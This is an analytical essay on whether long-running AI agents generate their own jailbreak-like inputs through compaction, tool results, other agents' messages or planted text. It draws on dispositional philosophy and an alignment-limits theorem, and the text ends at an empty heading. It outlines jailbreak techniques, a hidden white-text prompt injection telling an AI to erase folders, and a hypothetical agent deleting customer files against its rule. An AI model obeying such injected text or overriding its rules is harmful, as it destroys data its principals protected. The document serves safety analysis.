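# Jailbreak-like conditions that arise on their own in long AI agent runs

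## Agents, context and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers and companies often treat jailbreaks as a form of misuse, in which someone who wants the model to misbehave tries different wordings until one works. On that view, a model that misbehaves only under a jailbreak is safe with honest users.

Companies now run language models as agents, which work through a task for hours or days with little supervision. An agent reads a lot of text that no user typed, including files, web pages, error messages, reports from other agents, and its own earlier writing. Any of this text might affect the model as a jailbreak would, even though nobody intended it to.

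### The loop

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. Anthropic's 2024 guide *Building effective agents* uses the word only for systems in which the model directs its own process, and uses "workflow" for systems in which a programmer has set the order of the steps beforehand. The difference matters here because nobody can list in advance what an agent will read.

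Suppose a company's cloud storage is full of old exports, duplicate folders and abandoned projects. The company gives an agent access and asks it to tidy up, with one rule that it must never delete customer files. The job takes two days, and nobody watches most of it. The storage service doesn't enforce this rule, so if the agent sends a command to delete a customer's folder, the service will delete it.

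The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tools and stores its notes. The context is all the text the model reads before its next step, including its own earlier output. At the start of the storage job, the context is short. It contains the scaffold's standing instructions, a list of tools (for listing folders and opening, moving and deleting files) and the company's request with its one rule.

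In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes what happens next in Codex, the company's coding agent. The storage agent would work in much the same way. The scaffold sends the whole context to the model, which returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the contents of a folder. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the model's reasoning, the request and the result to the end of the context, and sends the whole context back. The model then responds again. This cycle repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool request, or the scaffold reaches a limit its programmers set, such as a maximum number of rounds.

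Codex sends the full history with each request instead of relying on OpenAI's servers to store it. The model retains nothing between requests, so its only record of the past six hours is the text in the request. Codex also generally adds to that text rather than editing it. If the user changes the agent's permissions halfway through, Codex appends a message with the new permissions and leaves the old one in place, partly because reusing an unchanged beginning makes each request cheaper. A long context can therefore contain both old and new permissions, hundreds of pages apart.

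The company's request stays the same length while the rest of the context grows. After a few hundred rounds, it is a few lines at the top of a very long document, followed by folder listings, file contents and the model's own writing. Suppose that at step 40 the model wrote that a folder called "archive_old" appeared to hold nothing in use. That sentence is still in the input at step 400. It may have been a hasty guess from the folder's name, but nothing in the context marks it as a guess. The model also influences the rest of the context by choosing which files to open. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents that start with only file paths and links and load the contents when they seem needed, so each discovery shapes what the agent looks at next.

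*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that a model's instructions, its user's messages, retrieved documents and its own reasoning form one continuous stream. Tags in that stream mark the reasoning as something to trust and the tool results as something to use but never obey.

Agent runs are getting longer. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), the research organisation METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it completes, about half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person that long. The agent itself may take much more or less time.

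### Summaries and notes

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens (chunks of text, often a word or part of a word) that one request can use, counting both input and output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the window, and then the scaffold has to remove some content or stop.

The usual remedy is compaction, which means replacing a long context with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. Bolin writes that an early version in Codex waited for the user to type a command, then sent the model the whole conversation with instructions for summarising it and used the resulting message as the new input. Codex now compacts automatically once the context passes a set size, and the result includes an encrypted item that only OpenAI's servers can decode. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also asks the model to summarise its own history, keeping design decisions,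 unresolved bugs and implementation details and dropping repetitive tool results. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic also describes a lighter form, in which the scaffold only clears old tool results.

In most of these versions the model writes the summary, and the summary then stands in for the history. The model can no longer check it against the original, because the original has left the context. (A scaffold may keep a log on disk, but a log helps only if the agent opens it.)

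An agent can also keep a memory file outside the context. It writes notes there while it works and reads them back later, so the notes survive a compaction and even a complete restart. The file can be as simple as a to-do list or a NOTES.md. In one of Anthropic's examples, a Claude model playing a Pokémon game kept maps, tallies of its progress and notes on which attacks had worked. After each reset, it read them and continued training sequences that lasted hours. The storage agent might keep a list of folders it has dealt with and a few working rules that it wrote for itself.

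Some scaffolds instead divide the work among agents. A lead agent gives part of the task to a sub-agent with a fresh context. The sub-agent may go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand, and the lead agent sees only that summary.

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, uses the term "memory policy" for the rule that sets what a loop keeps, drops, summarises, retrieves or rewrites between steps. This policy determines what the storage agent reads on the second morning. Some scaffolds pin the original instructions, so that "never delete customer files" stays in the context word for word. Others rely on the summary, which preserves the rule only as the model worded it.

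### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The US standards body NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user writes input to get round the restrictions on a model's output, such as refusals. Some techniques create a conflict between parts of the model's training. For example, an attacker may ask the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic "yes", because a model that starts by agreeing tends to go on agreeing, or ask it to play a character who has no rules. Other techniques put the request in a form that the model can read but that safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a rare language. An attacker can also spread the attempt over many turns, each of which looks harmless.

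The prompt injections that matter most for agents come from a third party, who puts instructions into something the model will later read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) called this indirect prompt injection, at a time when people assumed that attackers would type to the model themselves. The victim is often the user, who asks for a summary of a page and gets something else done in their name. NIST also recognises a direct form, in which the user's own text overrides the application designer's instructions. That overlap with jailbreaking may be one reason people use the two terms interchangeably. The programmer Willison (2024) criticised this habit in a post arguing that they mean different things.

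Prompt injection is possible because a language model has no separate channels for data and instructions. NIST compares it to SQL injection, in which a website passes text that a visitor typed into a form to its database, and the database runs the text as a command. The tags around a tool result mark it as data, but nothing outside the model enforces the distinction.

The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" both imply an attacker. A more neutral term is "inducing input", meaning any context that makes a model do what it would otherwise refuse or avoid. Successful jailbreaks and successful prompt injections are inducing inputs, but the definition doesn't depend on who wrote the text or why. A natural trigger is an inducing input that arises during operation without anyone trying to jailbreak the model.

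Who wrote the input affects how people classify the failure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. If someone tricks the storage agent into wiping a customer's folder, that is malicious use, but if the agent wipes the same folder after a chain of its own bad reasoning, that is a malfunction. The same weakness in the model may have allowed both deletions.

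### Can it, can it be made to, will it

People who test AI models ask three questions about any harmful behaviour, and the answers can differ.

In the storage case, the agent's ability to cause harm hardly needs a test, since it has a delete tool. Harder actions, such as breaking into a computer network, take more work to evaluate. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* concerns this kind of work, in which evaluators use carefully crafted prompts and outside tools to bring a model to the upper limit of its abilities. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, distinguishes what a model could enable somebody to accomplish from whether it behaves as its developers and users intended. A model can have dangerous abilities and still behave as intended.

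A jailbreak shows that a model can be made to do something. A single success is enough, because the claim is only that some input induces the behavior. Failure proves much less, since a tester who gets a thousand refusals from a thousand prompts has learned something about those prompts, but the next one may work. For the storage agent, a context counts only if the company's rule still holds and the model deletes the customer's files anyway. If the company has withdrawn the rule, it wants the files deleted.

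For a chatbot, misbehaving "unprompted" fairly clearly means misbehaving in response to ordinary questions. The word is harder to define for an agent, because a model never runs without a prompt, and by the thirtieth hour of the storage job the prompt is a long document that no human wrote or has read through. The most sensible meaning is "given only the context that ordinary work produces". If the agent deletes customer files under those conditions, that begins to look like a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way across the conditions that are normal for the system. Voudouris (2026) characterises dispositions by how behaviour depends on context, not by an average success rate.

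So the answer to the third question depends on what enters the model's context during ordinary work, which on a long agent run includes much more than the user's request.

### Four places an inducing input could come from

A self-generated trigger is text that an agent writes and that later affects it like a jailbreak. For example, an agent managing a company's storage might find a large folder of files with customers' names on them and reason that these are exports, that exports are copies, and that the "real" customer files must therefore be somewhere else. Nothing the company wrote supports this, but the reasoning stays in the context, and a hundred steps later the model treats it as settled. A summary can have the same effect without any reasoning. If it changes "Never delete customer files" to "keep active customer files", the rule no longer protects the folders of former customers.

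Tool results can also create these conditions. For example, an agent might open a document in which an office manager, years ago, told human staff to remove client folders ninety days after a contract ends. That was sensible advice for the staff, but no one meant it for an agent that can delete files. A tool result can create the same problem without containing an instruction. A storage service might return an error because the clean-up needs more free space to finish, when the only folder large enough to free that space belongs to the customers.

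The company may also run other agents. Suppose its billing agent sends the storage agent a list of 150 closed accounts and says they are safe to remove, meaning from the mailing list. The storage agent receives the message without the conversation that would have made this obvious, and the brisk tone suggests that the billing agent has already checked.

The last possibility is planted text. Someone outside the company with access to one shared folder uploads a document containing a line, perhaps in white letters on a white background, that orders any AI system reading it to erase the neighbouring folders. This is an ordinary prompt injection and not strictly a natural trigger, because somebody wrote it to redirect a model. It belongs on the list because the company and its staff did nothing to cause it, and because an agent that opens files for two days has many more chances to encounter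 such a line than a chatbot that answers one question.

None of the four requires the person in charge of the agent to want anything bad. Can a long run produce, on its own, the kind of input a jailbreaker would have to find? If so, does that happen often enough in ordinary work that "only misbehaves when someone jailbreaks it" is no longer reassuring?

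## When an inducible behaviour counts as a disposition

One successful jailbreak shows that a misbehaviour is inducible, meaning that at least one input makes the model do it. It is only weak evidence that the storage agent has a disposition to delete customer files, because that claim covers the whole range of contexts the agent's work normally produces, and nobody has tested most of them.

Philosophers have argued since the early twentieth century about what it takes for a thing to have a disposition. Their examples are mostly glasses, wires and poisons, but the difficult cases have close counterparts in AI agents.

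### What the glass would do

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. *Dispositions and Powers* (Friend and Kimpton-Nye, 2023) treats it as common ground that a thing may never do what it is disposed to do. The rule "whenever someone hits it, it breaks" doesn't capture fragility, because it holds trivially of anything that nobody ever hits. By that rule, an iron pot that is never hit is as fragile as a porcelain vase. Likewise, the rule "whenever the disk is full, it deletes files" holds trivially of an agent that has never met a full disk, because its record contains neither deletions nor refusals in that situation.

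The plain rule lacks a claim about what would happen. On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to give a particular response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it met that stimulus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all accepted this analysis.

Applying the analysis requires naming a stimulus and a response, and the word "fragile" specifies neither. It's unclear whether a glass must break when hit to count as fragile, or whether breaking when twisted is enough. The encyclopedia therefore calls fragility a "conventional" disposition, and reserves "canonical" for descriptions that state both explicitly, such as the disposition to break in response to a blow. "Unsafe" is also a conventional word. One person may mean that a model breaks rules when a clever attacker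 asks it to, and another that it breaks rules in the thirtieth hour of an ordinary job. These two people could agree on every fact about a jailbreak and still disagree about whether the model is unsafe.

Under the simple analysis, the behaviour produced by any successful jailbreak counts as a disposition once the stimulus is named. If a certain string gets the model to delete files, it is true that the model is disposed to delete files when it reads that string, but this only restates the result of the experiment.

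### Finks, antidotes and the man who hates styrofoam

The simple analysis also gives wrong answers, and the philosopher C. B. Martin found the best-known ones. In his example, a dead wire is attached to a device, the electro-fink, that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live at that moment. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the simple analysis counts the wire as live even though it's dead. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead at the moment of contact. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, pointed out that the reversed device could simply be a fast circuit-breaker. He called a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as someone put it to the test.

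A scaffold can work as a fink. Suppose the storage company's scaffold sends every request that contains the word "delete" to a second, more cautious model. A tester who asks the agent to delete customer files will see repeated refusals. The model that handles all other requests might have complied at once, and it will receive the request if the wording is "free up some space" instead.

Other protections leave the disposition in place but block its effect. A glass packed in thick foam won't break if you hit the box, but most people would still call the glass fragile. Philosophers say that the foam "masks" its fragility. Kroll's *Teleological Dispositions* (2017) discusses a poison that is already killing someone when they take the antidote. The antidote stops further damage, but what they swallowed was still a poison. The storage service could act as an antidote by rejecting any command to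 delete a customer folder. The agent would still send the command, but someone who counted only lost files would conclude that the agent was safe.

A disposition can also show up in behaviour when whatever was masking it disappears. Suppose the model tends to treat old folders as rubbish, and only the company's rule at the top of its context holds it back. If a compaction drops the rule, the tendency can show even though nothing harmful was added to the context. A natural trigger can therefore be the loss of text, and a tester who searches a log for the sentence that set the agent off may find nothing.

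Lewis wasn't sure that masks were a separate problem. We could define a poison as something that kills if you swallow it without its antidote, and he suspected that choosing between this description and one that treats the antidote as a mask was a matter of bookkeeping. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen went further and defended the simple analysis. On their view, the packed glass is disposed to break when hit without the packing, but not disposed to break simply when hit. The same move would turn "this agent is safe" into "this agent is safe behind a service that blocks deletions", which is a better statement for a company to record, whether or not their analysis is right.

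A thing can also produce the response without having the disposition. Lewis describes a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when you hit it. A man who hates styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks whenever anyone hits it, but it isn't fragile in the ordinary sense, because fragile things break by a more direct process. Likewise, if a faulty tool erased a folder every time an agent listed its contents, files would disappear even though the agent had no tendency to delete them.

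Lewis kept the conditional but revised it. Roughly, a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property (one that doesn't depend on its surroundings) that would, together with the stimulus, cause the response if the thing kept that property long enough. The live wire with the reversed device counts as live because its free electrons would conduct the current if the device did not interfere. In a language model, the obvious candidate for this property is the weights, the numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed throughout a run.

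### How many of the cases

The repair still ties each disposition to one conditional. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argued that no single conditional is adequate, and their argument is the most useful one for jailbreaks.

Some philosophers try to avoid finks and masks, cases where something changes a disposition or blocks its effect when the stimulus occurs, by stating the stimulus very exactly. For example, they might define a fragile thing as one that would break if you dropped it on Earth from one metre, through air of a given density, onto a surface of a given hardness. But suppose a sturdy concrete block has an Achilles' heel. It survives heavy blows but breaks if it lands on one particular corner at exactly the right angle and force. If those happened to be the conditions in the definition, the block would count as fragile. A crystal glass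 could also survive that one drop even though almost any other would shatter it. So whether a thing breaks under one exact set of conditions doesn't settle whether it is fragile.

They propose that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain condition if and only if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the specific cases of that condition. The crystal glass is fragile because it breaks in nearly all kinds of drop, while the block isn't because it breaks in only one kind out of a great many. The proposal also explains how one object can be more fragile than another, which a conditional can't do because it is either true or false.

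A jailbreak shows that one exact context induces a behaviour, but not what share of contexts would. It therefore counts as an isolated weakness rather than a disposition until someone shows otherwise.

Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, found a gap in the proposal that matters for language models, which usually choose each token partly at random. If a plate has a 99% chance of breaking on any drop, it isn't simply true of any kind of drop that the plate would break, so by a strict reading the plate isn't fragile at all. Manley and Wasserman suggested replacing "would" with "would probably". Vetter objected that this requires two thresholds, one for how probable the breaking must be in each kind of drop and another for how many kinds must reach it. She preferred to treat each complete course of events as its own case, so that one count is enough. By her method,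 a hundred runs of the same context are a hundred cases.

For an agent, the count can take the form of a weighted sum. Let *p(c)* be the chance that the model misbehaves in context *c*, and let *w(c)* be the share of the agent's contexts that are *c* in its operating distribution, the range of contexts it meets in actual use with their frequencies. The strength of the disposition is then the sum of *w(c)* × *p(c)* over all contexts. Inducibility needs only one context where *p(c)* is substantial, and *w(c)* doesn't enter into it. ("Substantial" is necessary because random choice gives almost any output some minute chance in almost any context.)

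The weights in this sum also help with an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises against Manley and Wasserman. There are infinitely many ways to drop a glass, and it's hard to say what a proportion of them would be, or which should count for more. Contexts of limited length are finite in number, but counting them equally would be useless because almost all of them are noise. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 200,000, the number of full-length contexts has a million zeros. Weighting contexts by how often they occur in use limits the count to those that matter. The weights can't depend only on past frequency, though, because contexts that could easily have come up also belong in the range. For example, a company whose disk has never filled up still wants to know what the agent would do if it did.

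Two models with the same average failure rate can also fail for different reasons. Suppose the company runs a thousand clean-ups. One model has a 1% chance of deleting customer files in each run. Another always deletes them in the ten runs where a summary has dropped the rule against deleting them, and never otherwise. Both will delete files in about ten runs, but pinning the rule would fix only the second model. This is a good reason to follow Voudouris in describing a disposition by how behaviour depends on context, and to keep the average as one figure among others.

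How large a proportion is "suitable" depends on the stakes. Failing once in ten thousand uses would be excellent for a spell-checker but dangerous for a brake. Manley and Wasserman first wrote "most" and later changed it to "suitable proportion". "Most" would be far too lax for anything that can do serious harm.

In later work Vetter dropped the stimulus and treated dispositions as a kind of possibility, closer to "can break" than to "would break if". On her view, a thing is still disposed to break only if it breaks in a large enough share of the relevant cases. One jailbreak is therefore not proof enough, though her emphasis on possibility may seem to suggest it is.

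### A glass, a clerk and two models

A glass that breaks only when one exact musical note sounds will survive being dropped, hit or put in the dishwasher. In most houses it is like the concrete block, and nobody would call it fragile. But on a shelf in a church where the organist plays that note every Sunday, the same glass does tend to break, and anyone who wants to keep it should move it. The note is equally specific in both places, so whether the glass tends to break depends on how often the note sounds in its normal surroundings.

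Suppose an honest clerk would steal from the till only under hypnosis. People hesitate to call him a thief, both because hypnotists rarely visit offices and because the theft wouldn't come from anything he wants or thinks. If a hypnotist came in every afternoon, only the second reason would remain. The clerk would be as honest as ever, but his employer should still take him off the till. Whether he is a good man is then a separate question from whether the money is safe. A company with an agent on its servers mostly needs to answer the second kind of question, which is whether the agent will do harm in the conditions it actually meets.

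Some models fail only on an optimised string of nonsense, which a program finds by trying and changing huge numbers of token sequences until one gets past the model's refusals. A 100,000-token vocabulary allows 10^100 sequences of twenty tokens, so a folder of old exports will not contain that string by accident. The failure is inducible, but the model has no meaningful disposition to fail in an ordinary clean-up. This holds only if nobody is trying to cause trouble. If an outsider can put a file in a shared folder, the string will appear as often as attackers choose to put it there, however rare it is among possible strings. People who defend a system against attackers therefore have good reason to care about a single successful string and to ignore what proportion of possible strings would work.

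The last case is a model that fails on a summary it tends to write itself. Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 ordinary clean-ups, the model's own compaction changes the company's rule to "keep active customer files", and that in 150 of those runs the model then deletes the folders of former customers. In 15% of ordinary runs, it has deleted files that the original rule protected without anyone attacking it, which is a disposition by almost any standard.

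A tester could easily produce the same failure by pasting the summary into a fresh context as a prefill, which is text presented as though it came from earlier in the model's own run. The agent would then delete files about 75% of the time. This experiment measures *p(c)* but not *w(c)*, so a sceptic could fairly object that the tester, not the agent, supplied the summary. To measure *w(c)*, someone has to start the agent on ordinary work and see how often it writes such a summary itself. Whether real models often do so is an empirical question. If they do, the summary matters even if its wording is as strange as the nonsense string, because the model keeps producing it.

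This also changes the case of the clerk. Suppose no hypnotist ever comes, but the clerk habitually stares at the office clock until he puts himself into a trance. He may still be blameless, but the trance is now an ordinary part of his working day, and he causes it himself.

### Whose disposition is it?

In that example, the model issued the delete commands and the storage service carried them out, but the scaffold had requested the summary and then discarded the original rule. It isn't obvious which of them has the disposition.

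Lewis would look for the intrinsic property that causes the behaviour. In his example, Willie is a weak pacifist whose very large brother is neither weak nor a pacifist, and anyone who bothers Willie gets hurt. Lewis thought that the disposition belongs to the brother, whose own strength and temper would cause the harm, and that it is wrong to describe Willie as dangerous to mess with. He also allowed that two things together can form a system with its own dispositions, as a person and a yellow disc do when seeing the disc gives the person a sensation of yellow.

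On this view, two copies of the same weights have the same dispositions, whatever scaffold each runs in. Both copies may be disposed to delete old folders when the rule is missing. But if one scaffold keeps the rule in context and the other drops it when summarising, only the system that drops it is disposed to delete customer folders during long clean-ups.

McKitrick thinks that a thing can gain or lose a disposition when only its surroundings change. Her thesis, *The metaphysics of dispositions* (1999), gives the example of something vulnerable that stops being vulnerable when a fortress is built around it, although the thing itself hasn't changed. Sydney Shoemaker gave an earlier example, a key that loses its disposition to open his front door when someone changes the lock. Philosophers who hold that dispositions are intrinsic reply that the key only ever had a disposition to open locks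 of a certain type, which it still has. Park disputes both McKitrick's definition of an extrinsic disposition and her six examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports McKitrick's view but lists many philosophers who disagree.

For an agent, this disagreement affects the label more than the facts. "Vulnerable" is probably the best word for a model whose scaffold lets its instructions decay, and McKitrick's account lets us apply it to the model. Lewis's account has a practical advantage because it separates the properties that stay with the weights from those that depend on a particular installation. A company that moves a model to a new scaffold keeps the model's dispositions but has to test the system again. It also has to retest after a change that seems minor, such as a new instruction for writing summaries.

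### Surroundings the model makes for itself

Someone defending the model can use the intrinsic view to argue that if an agent behaves well in fresh contexts and badly in bloated ones, the fault lies with the contexts. A glass doesn't become more fragile when someone carries it from a cabinet to a building site. Likewise, the model's weights are the same at step 4,000 as at step 1, so its surroundings have changed but the model hasn't.

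When a glass breaks on a building site, we can blame the surroundings, because the glass didn't create them. A long-running agent is more like an engine that runs perfectly when cold but seizes at the temperature it reaches after an hour on the road. Heat makes it seize, and the metal is the same as before, but the engine is still defective because running produces the heat and the engine is meant to run for an hour. Similarly, an agent whose job takes two days normally works with a context full of its own reasoning and summaries. A test that always begins with a clean context doesn't cover those conditions.

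A defender of the agent can argue that the failure belongs to the system, because a different scaffold might have kept the rule word for word. That seems right, but it doesn't support the claim that the agent misbehaves only when someone jailbreaks it, since no one jailbroke it here. The model also shares responsibility, because another model in the same scaffold might have written a summary that kept the rule.

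If a model regularly weakens its own instructions by summarising them poorly and then breaks them, the indirect route is no reason not to call it dangerous. One could object that writing a poor summary is not the same as deleting files, and that the summary did the damage. But in Lewis's simplified account, HIV does not kill people directly. It weakens their defences, and other infections kill them, yet we still call it a lethal virus. Unlike "fragile", "lethal" applies even when the harm comes about indirectly, and "dangerous" is surely like "lethal" in this respect.

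The reply is weaker for triggers that the model had little part in making. When a storage service returns an error that pushes the agent towards the customers' folder, the text comes from the service, not the model. Such errors may still be part of normal operation, in which case the system's record has to include what happens after them. But the model didn't cause them, even if they can be expected.

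### Character and situation

Psychologists and philosophers have had a similar argument about people. In an experiment Stanley Milgram published in 1963, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Of the 40 men, 26 continued to the highest switch, at 450 volts. Few people would have called those 26 cruel beforehand. In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris drew on this and similar experiments to argue that people rarely have broad traits, such as honesty or compassion, that hold across very different situations. They may have narrower ones, such as honesty about money among friends.

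Doris's conclusion fits agents fairly well. "This model is honest" may be too broad to be true or false, but a tester can check a narrower claim such as "this model keeps to its instructions for the first hour of a file clean-up". The conclusion also suggests that the model's defender is wrong to take comfort from the power of situations. If ordinary pressure from a man in a lab coat is enough to change how people behave, then it matters a great deal how often they face that kind of pressure.

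The main reply to Doris comes from Rachana Kamtekar and other defenders of the older idea of character. They argue that character includes how a person understands a situation and reasons about what to do in it, and is not a habit of producing the same outward behaviour everywhere. Two people in Milgram's laboratory could therefore have understood their situations very differently. A low rate of good behaviour in one unusual set-up doesn't show that nobody has a character in this fuller sense.

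The reply also applies to agents, with one complication. A volunteer's understanding of the experiment stays in his head, but an agent's is written into its context, where it becomes part of the situation the model faces at the next step. The sentence that the storage agent wrote about the "archive_old" folder at step 40 was its interpretation at the time, but by step 400 it is part of the agent's situation. Testers can take the log of a run that ended badly, remove that one sentence and run the agent again from the same point, which Milgram could not do with his volunteers.

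## The argument that long runs supply their own triggers

An agent that works for days might write or come across its own jailbreak, with nobody attacking it. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. Inducing inputs exist for harmful behaviours.
2. A long run takes the model through many contexts, and the agent's own writing makes up part of each.
3. Some of these contexts are inducing inputs.
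4. A behaviour that normal operation regularly triggers is a disposition.

If all four premises are true, a long-running agent has dispositions to harm that a short conversation would reveal only with a jailbreaker's help. Premise 3 most needs support, because it doesn't follow from the first two. Even if some contexts would make the storage agent delete a customer's files, it could pass through thousands of contexts without meeting one of them. The argument needs evidence of how often ordinary work produces such a context, and of what happens afterwards.

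### Why inducing inputs exist

A successful jailbreak is an input that induces a particular behaviour. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, such an input exists for every behaviour that training has made rare but not removed.

Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence on a behaviour, such as honesty, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's score is the average over the sentences it might write next. Wolf and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight α, and a well-behaved component, with weight 1 − α. A well-trained model has a tiny α, so its score is close to +1.

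You can divide any model's output this way on paper, so the split itself adds no assumption. The argument's assumptions are about the bad writer. Its weight must be above zero. Its average score must be no higher than some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. Its text must also remain distinguishable from the good writer's, so that each new sentence it writes adds, on average, at least a fixed amount β of evidence for the bad writer, measured on a logarithmic scale.

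Given these assumptions, for any margin ε there is a prompt of at most (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β sentences that pushes the model's score below γ + ε. The prompt works because the model continues a text in the style of whoever seems to have written it. Each sentence in the bad writer's style multiplies the bad writer's odds by about e^β, so enough of them overcome even a tiny starting weight. Training that makes the bad writer a thousand times rarer helps little, since with β at 5 it adds less than a sentence and a half to the prompt.

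Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B chat, a model from Meta. They trained a copy of it to be disagreeable and had the copy write prompts for the original model. The original began to turn disagreeable after about three sentences. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. With their estimates of α and β and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives a length between one and seven sentences.

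You could dispute premise 1 by denying that the bad writer has any weight for the worst behaviours, since the theorem doesn't apply to a behaviour that training has removed completely. It's hard to see how anyone could confirm such a removal, however many refusals a tester collects. But the theorem applies only if there is a whole writer who stays bad, and the tiny chance that a model gives to almost any output doesn't amount to one. For a particular grave harm, then, the jailbreaks that people have found support premise 1 better than the theorem does. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, which is enough for a delete command, but a harmful project of several hundred steps would require the model to stay bad throughout.

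A company can also make premise 1 false for a particular action by blocking the action outside the model. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an instruction in the prompt, which the model may disregard, with a check that the surrounding software runs before carrying out a command. If the check fails, the command doesn't run, whatever reasoning the model has produced. Where such a check is possible, it is the best answer to the whole argument. But the storage agent has to delete some folders, so the check would need to distinguish a customer's old exports from the company's own, and the company may have brought in the agent because no simple program could do that.

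Even if premise 1 is true, it doesn't establish how often triggers arise in long runs. The theorem builds its prompt from sentences drawn from the bad writer, and Wolf and colleagues also prove that most prompts drawn this way will work if they are long enough. But the storage agent reads folder listings, invoices, error messages and text that it wrote while behaving well. How often a stretch of such text resembles the bad writer's depends on the company's files and the model's habits, and α and β don't determine it.

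Akkil and colleagues extend the theorem from attackers' prompts to long autonomous runs and argue that training and filtering can't guarantee safety there. The theorem supports this, but a system without that guarantee could still fail only once in a billion runs.

### Ten ambiguous steps

The mechanism behind the theorem also works on text that nobody wrote as an attack. Suppose the model can continue the storage job as either a careful character or a careless one who treats old files as rubbish, and the odds of the careless one start at 1 to 999. The model then writes "this folder looks like junk". A careful character might write that too, but a careless one is twice as likely to, so the remark doubles the odds to 2 to 999. Each similar remark doubles them again, and after ten in total they are 1,024 to 999, or about even. The agent hasn't broken any rule yet, but when it next has to decide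 whether to delete a folder, it is about as likely to act carelessly as carefully.

A step can also make the careless character less likely. If the agent now stops to ask the company who owns a folder, and the careful character is twenty times as likely to do that, the odds of the careless character fall to about 51 to 999, or a 5% chance.

Steps without a junk remark are evidence too. Say the careless character makes a junk remark in 20% of its steps and the careful one in 10%. A step without a remark is then slightly more typical of the careful character (90% against 80%), so it multiplies the odds of the careless one by 8/9. After a hundred steps with ten junk remarks, the odds of the careless character would be about 1 to 39,000, far lower than at the start. Ten remarks in a row would be worrying, but ten in a hundred steps is what you would expect from the careful character.

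This is a good reason to doubt premise 3 for text that the agent writes itself. If the model weighs the evidence perfectly, the careless character's average share across many runs stays exactly where it started, because the careful character seldom writes the steps that would raise it. A share that starts at 0.1% can reach 50% in at most one run in 500, because those runs alone would account for the whole 0.1% average.

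Wolf and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about conversations. When an attacker works over many turns, each well-behaved reply stays in the context as evidence for the good writer, and the attacker needs more text to overcome it. They estimate that each sentence of good replies adds roughly one and a half to three sentences to the attack length that guarantees success. On this view, an agent should become safer over a long run because it builds up a record of good conduct.

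That protection has limits. The storage agent doesn't write the files it opens, so a folder full of a careless former employee's notes could shift the odds on its own. Real models may also give too much weight to a few recent or striking sentences. Compaction can do the most damage. A summary might drop a hundred careful steps as routine and keep the remark that a folder is junk because it looks like a finding.

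### Characters that are hard to leave

The odds example treats the two characters alike, so the model can slide into carelessness and back out again. Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)*, conjectured that bad characters are easier to enter than to leave. The name comes from Waluigi, Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Nardo proposed that training a model to have a good property makes the exact opposite easier to bring out, because a description of the good character already contains most of a description of the bad one. According to *Waluigi Effect*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, another supposed cause is the amount of fiction in the training data in which a nice character turns out to have been evil all along.

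Nardo reasoned that a chatbot should get stuck in rudeness sooner or later, because polite people are always polite while rude people are only sometimes rude. One rude reply therefore rules out the polite character for good, but a polite reply fits either character.

Nardo called this tentative, and the evidence was a set of conversations from early 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and did not turn friendly again. Conversations that people choose to post don't reliably show how often a chatbot recovers, since people are less likely to post a brief lapse. Another post, *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, disputes the claim about training, at least for good properties that are simple and already present in the training text. A character who seems wicked in a story sometimes turns out to have been pretending, so rudeness doesn't fully rule out a good character.

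The asymmetry also doesn't make a bad turn inevitable. For example, a chatbot might be equally likely to be a good character, who is always polite, or a bad one, who has a 50% chance of being rude in each reply and stays rude after the first time. Each polite reply doubles the odds that the chatbot is the good character, so after ten the odds are 1,024 to 1. However long the conversations last, at most half turn rude, because the other half had the good character from the start.

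This changes if the chatbot takes account of only its last ten replies. Its odds for the good character can then never rise above 1,024 to 1, so however long it has been polite, its next reply still has about a 1 in 2,050 chance of being rude. Once its last ten replies are all rude, it has no evidence left of a polite character and stays rude. A real context window holds far more than ten replies, so the effect would be much weaker. But an agent that repeatedly loses the record of its own good behaviour is closer to this chatbot than to the one that remembers everything.

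### From one step to a thousand

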